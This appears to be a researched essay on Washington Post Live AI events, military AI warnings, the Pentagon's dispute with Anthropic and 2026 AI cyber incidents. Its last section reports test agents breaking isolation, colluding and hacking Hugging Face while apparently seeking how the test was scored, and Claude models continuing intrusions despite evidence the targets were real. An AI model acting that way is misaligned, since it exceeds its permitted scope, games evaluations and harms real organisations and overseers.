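Hoffman returned to Post Live in September 2025 with Siddhartha Mukherjee, a cancer scientist. Ignatius interviewed them about the AI health start-up they had founded and the future of scientific discovery, according to Washington Post Live's episode notes. The start-up, Manas AI, uses AI to look for new drugs, so both guests were discussing the benefits of a technology they were selling. Hoffman also gave an interview at that year's Atlantic Festival to Josh Tyrangiel, who had interviewed him in June 2024 and had since moved to *The Atlantic*. PBS's *Reid Hoffman on AI* (2025) describes the festival interview as Hoffman making "the case for AI".

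Ignatius also spoke to Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, and Google's James Manyika about the economy and the workforce. Speakers from the Vatican, the United Nations and Kenya then held a roundtable on the digital divide, everyday life and human trust. The notes don't name them, but the Vatican's speaker was almost certainly Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises it on AI. The University of Maryland's *‘Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All,’ UMD Leaders Urge* lists him among the speakers.

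The roundtable's subjects were the closest the summit came to the criticism of 2023. But people who talk about a digital divide usually fear that AI will reach too few people, as Makanju did when she talked about broadband, while Whittaker and Haugen worried about what AI would do to the people it reached.

The university's session is the best documented, because the university wrote it up. Pines described a free AI certificate that had attracted 30,000 registrations in four months, and AI tutors that could adjust to a student's pace and set practice quizzes. Daumé said technologists could not make AI benefit everyone without help from other fields, and that universities were well placed to provide it. He may be right, but the university paid for the event and had an interest in promoting that view.

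### Had the emphasis moved from risks to benefits?

Post Live's guests and topics changed between 2023 and 2025. Washington Post Live advertised conversations in October 2023 about the "promise, risks and future of AI", and three of the seven newsroom guests were campaigners critical of the industry. According to UMBC's announcement, the goal in September 2025 was to explore how AI was reshaping the economy, work, education, health and humanity. The named speakers included no campaigner comparable to Whittaker or Haugen.

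The podcast follows the same pattern. It ran twelve episodes between 20 June and the end of 2025, and the descriptions from The Washington Post and Washington Post Live mention AI in eight of them. Four of those were about health care, and another was the sports episode, which advertised AI as "revolutionizing" athletics. None of the eight descriptions mentions AI safety or regulation.

There are several reasons not to make too much of this. Earlier events also covered AI's benefits. The June 2024 summit had a session on medicine, and the one in March covered tools for blind people. Regulation was still a topic in February 2025, when Obernolte gave a whole interview about it. Three of the four health care episodes had a sponsor from the health industry, so the choice of subject may reflect who was paying as much as what anyone thought about AI. The descriptions are also advertisements and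 may not show what speakers said. For example, a conversation about AI and the workforce could consist entirely of warnings about unemployment.

Hoffman offers a slightly better comparison because he appeared at both the June 2024 and September 2025 summits. His agenda in 2024 included the risks of the coming decade, while the main item in 2025 was a start-up. But in 2025 he also had a different interviewer and brought his business partner, and either could explain the difference.

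The change also extended well beyond the Post. In November 2023, a week after Post Live's October event, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the first in a series of international AI summits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who leads the Carnegie Endowment think tank and has attended all four summits, sees the Paris meeting of February 2025 as a pivot towards economic opportunity, according to Carnegie podcast notes. He attributes this partly to European governments no longer wanting to be known only as regulators. With governments and AI companies both talking more about growth, Post Live would have had to resist this shift to keep its 2023 balance.

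It is much less clear that the guests themselves had become less worried. In January 2026, four months after appearing at the Global AI Summit, Georgieva warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos about what AI would do to entry-level jobs. She said AI was already changing which skills employers wanted and might raise some workers' pay, but she was particularly concerned about younger people, Fortune (2026) reported.

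## What did military and security guests warn about?

Alexandr Wang, General Mark Milley and Jen Easterly each warned Post Live's audience of a different way AI could endanger the United States. Wang worried that the military would use AI that was not ready. Milley wanted to make sure that no rival adopted military AI faster or better. Easterly mainly feared that terrorists and criminals would misuse AI. A government has to deal with all these dangers at once, and reducing one can make another worse.

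### Wang on immature AI

Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares data that other companies use to train their models, when he spoke at the Futurist Summit in October 2023. He said that someone would decide, "rightly or wrongly", to "deploy a very immature AI system" and put soldiers at risk. He wanted people to think about the difference between mature AI and "hype-driven AI technology", The Spokesman-Review reported.

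Scale had won a $249 million contract the year before to supply AI to the Defense Department, and its customers included the Army and the Air Force. As an established supplier, Scale was partly warning buyers about its competitors when it warned about immature AI.

Six weeks later, Wang (2023) gave the Senate a fuller version of the argument in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*. He urged the military to adopt AI "rapidly and efficiently", but also wanted Congress to require tests before deployment, with stricter tests for riskier uses. He pointed out that testing was already a standard part of buying almost any military equipment, but that no such process existed for AI. He proposed $100 million for testing and $200 million for putting AI to use in each of the armed services. Scale sold testing as well as data, so it could expect to benefit from both kinds of spending. The advice was still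 sensible, because software that picks out targets should be tested at least as thoroughly as a truck.

Stefanie Tompkins, director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, discussed AI's impact on society and the future of military technology at the March 2024 summit, according to podcast notes from Washington Post Live. At another event that July, she said DARPA was working on how to consider the "ethical, legal and societal implications of our new technology", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024).

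### Milley on robotic militaries

David Ignatius interviewed Milley in June 2024, nine months after Milley retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Milley predicted that "sophisticated militaries" such as those of the United States, Russia and China would "become robotic" over the next 10 to 15 years, MeriTalk reported. He said the world was close to seeing "a pilot-less Air Force, a sailor-less Navy, a crew-less tank", but that "it won't be 100 percent" and people would still serve.

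A few weeks later, Milley said in Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst “the most fundamental change”* (2024) that up to a third of the American military could be robotic and driven by AI within the same period. That would be a large change but well short of an air force without pilots, and the estimate is probably a better guide to what he expected.

Milley told Ignatius that whoever made the best military use of AI would have "a decisive advantage", and said, "I want that nation to be the United States". He thought non-state groups could gain one too, and mentioned terrorist organisations. That August he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued that the United States was not ready for the kind of war that was coming, as Kelly reported in *Why the U.S. isn’t ready for wars of the future* (2024).

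The forecast period ends between 2034 and 2039, so it is too early to judge whether it was right. The war in Ukraine offers some early evidence. Drones that can navigate by themselves hit their targets around 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for other drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One reason is that self-navigating drones don't need a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam.

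But a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* said that "AI is really hard", and that Ukrainian developers had found a much simpler way to counter jamming by attaching the drone to a cable. Because a person still flies these drones, militaries could become as robotic as Milley predicted while relying on less AI than he expected.

Adam Bry, the chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, had closed the March summit with a demonstration. He talked about Ukraine and about why China's prominence in the drone industry threatened American security, according to the notes for Washington Post Live's *Adam Bry on the future of drones*. Jamming had defeated many of Skydio's earlier drones in Ukraine. Asked in Axios' *Skydio CEO* (2024) when robots alone would wage wars, Bry answered "Never", which is compatible with Milley's forecast of a mixed force.

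### Easterly on voluntary promises and terrorism

CISA director Easterly, who followed Milley on stage, thought the government was relying too much on companies' promises. "There is no real teeth to these voluntary agreements," she said, according to IT Brew's *Voluntary agreements to fight deepfakes aren’t enough, CISA chief warns* (2024).

She was talking mainly about promises to fight election deepfakes. But the voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies, including Scale, made to the White House in 2023 had the same weakness, since they set no penalty for a company that broke them. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to identify AI-generated content.

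Easterly was less sceptical in May 2023, when she advised companies to "think about self-regulation", according to Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says* (2023). Thirteen months later she wanted legislation, and said the country could not let companies "continue to operate with complete impunity". A Microsoft speaker said in Aspen Security Forum's *From Cybercrime to Deepfakes* that companies made voluntary commitments on deepfakes partly because they could see that regulation was not going to come together. If so, the commitments were a stopgap, and Easterly was complaining that no legislation had replaced them.

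Her warning about terrorism drew on her time as head of counterterrorism at the National Security Council. Officials used to talk about al-Qaeda's chief bomb maker, she said, and "now think about Al-Qaeda as chief AI officer". She called herself a "tech optimist" and did not want the audience to call her a "doomer". In the remarks that MeriTalk quoted, she didn't explain what a terrorist group could do with AI that it couldn't already do, which makes the warning hard to assess.

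In February 2024, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House, told Post Live that companies "need to do more" to identify deepfakes, and she urged "responsible" ones to consider watermarks, according to CyberScoop's *White House ramping up efforts to combat deepfakes*. Weeks earlier, a fake recording of President Biden's voice had urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Neuberger also looked to Congress for "new laws". Watermarks help only if the company behind the tool adds them, and someone planning to deceive voters can pick a tool from a company that doesn't.

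### Why the remedies conflict

Wang wanted the Pentagon to have both speed and testing, which is possible only to the extent that the tests are quick. If the Pentagon tested every risky system for a year before using it, AI would be less likely to fail soldiers in combat, but a rival that skipped the tests would get its systems a year earlier. If the Pentagon also skipped them, it would keep pace but take the risk that Wang described.

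Access to models creates a similar problem. If a company lets anyone download its model, allies and defence suppliers can build on it quickly and outside researchers can look for faults, but terrorists and rival armies can download it too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's openly released model. A company can instead keep its model private and train it to refuse requests about weapons or hacking. That obstructs some attackers, but the model may also refuse a soldier or security team with a legitimate reason to ask.

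Even making AI more reliable has a drawback, because a reliable system is also more useful to attackers. Some measures avoid this problem, such as better protection against theft, which keeps a model from rival states and criminals and does little to slow down the military that bought it. But most large decisions about military AI involve a trade-off, and one of them ended up in court in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

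Anthropic allowed the military to use its model, Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but Anthropic refused.

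Within a week, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

The limit on autonomous weapons is the one most relevant to the danger Wang described. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Milley expressed a similar view in June 2023, while he was still the country's top military officer. He said the United States had resolved that people should continue to make life-or-death decisions, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war* (2023). The Pentagon could agree with that and still object to a supplier enforcing it. Thayer (2026) makes this objection in *AFPI Responds to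 Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, arguing that the military faces "operational uncertainty" if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

Two of the three appeals judges who heard the case also worried about unreliable AI, but they drew a different conclusion than Amodei did. Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their argument seems too broad, because it would also count against other companies' models, which are hard to predict too. It is at least as good a reason for keeping a person in charge of the weapon.

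The dispute is also relevant to the danger Milley warned about. The Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's restrictions so that it could make full use of the technology in wartime, but it gave up one of the best models available when it expelled Anthropic. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

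Anthropic's limit on surveillance concerns misuse by the American government, a risk that none of the three warnings covered. Easterly listed only "malicious actors", terrorists, criminals and "rogue nations" as possible misusers.

The courts have disagreed about the designations, which the government made under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California set one aside, writing that the government's record justifying its actions "is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured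 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Skydio's published principles had long said it would not put weapons on its drones. But in June 2026 Bry said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong" and that arming drones was "not our place to decide", according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). The digital rights group EFF responded that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' ethics than on any law.

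Both cases support Easterly's view of voluntary promises. Skydio could drop its promise without a penalty. Anthropic's case extends that view, because the government punished the company for keeping its limits. A law limiting autonomous weapons would have bound both the companies and the Pentagon.

### AI agents and hacking

Cyber incidents since 2025 have included both misuse and failures. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, only a few of which succeeded. Easterly had feared this kind of misuse, though by a terrorist group rather than a state, and the case also bears on Milley's concern about rivals. Claude sometimes invented results, which hindered the hackers, so a more reliable model would have helped them more.

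No hostile group was behind the best-known incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

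Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models, also during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued.

These incidents fit Wang's broad concern about AI that fails in use, but the cause was different. Wang worried about systems that were too immature for the job, while the agents of 2026 were good enough at hacking to get into real companies and failed by not staying within the test. The accidents resulted from tests that AI companies run partly as a precaution against misuse, to learn whether a model could help attackers.

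Wang now works at Meta, a leading AI developer. In early 2025, while still at Scale, he said the company had bought a full-page advertisement in the Post saying that "America must win the AI war", according to a GoTranscript transcript. That June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired him to lead its AI work. The deal is relevant mainly to the race to adopt AI, since it suggests how much companies will pay to keep up with one another. It is little evidence of whether Wang still holds his earlier view of testing. In August 2026, CNN reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test.

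California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, AI companies could face a legal penalty for weak safeguards even though Congress has not passed the legislation Easterly asked for.
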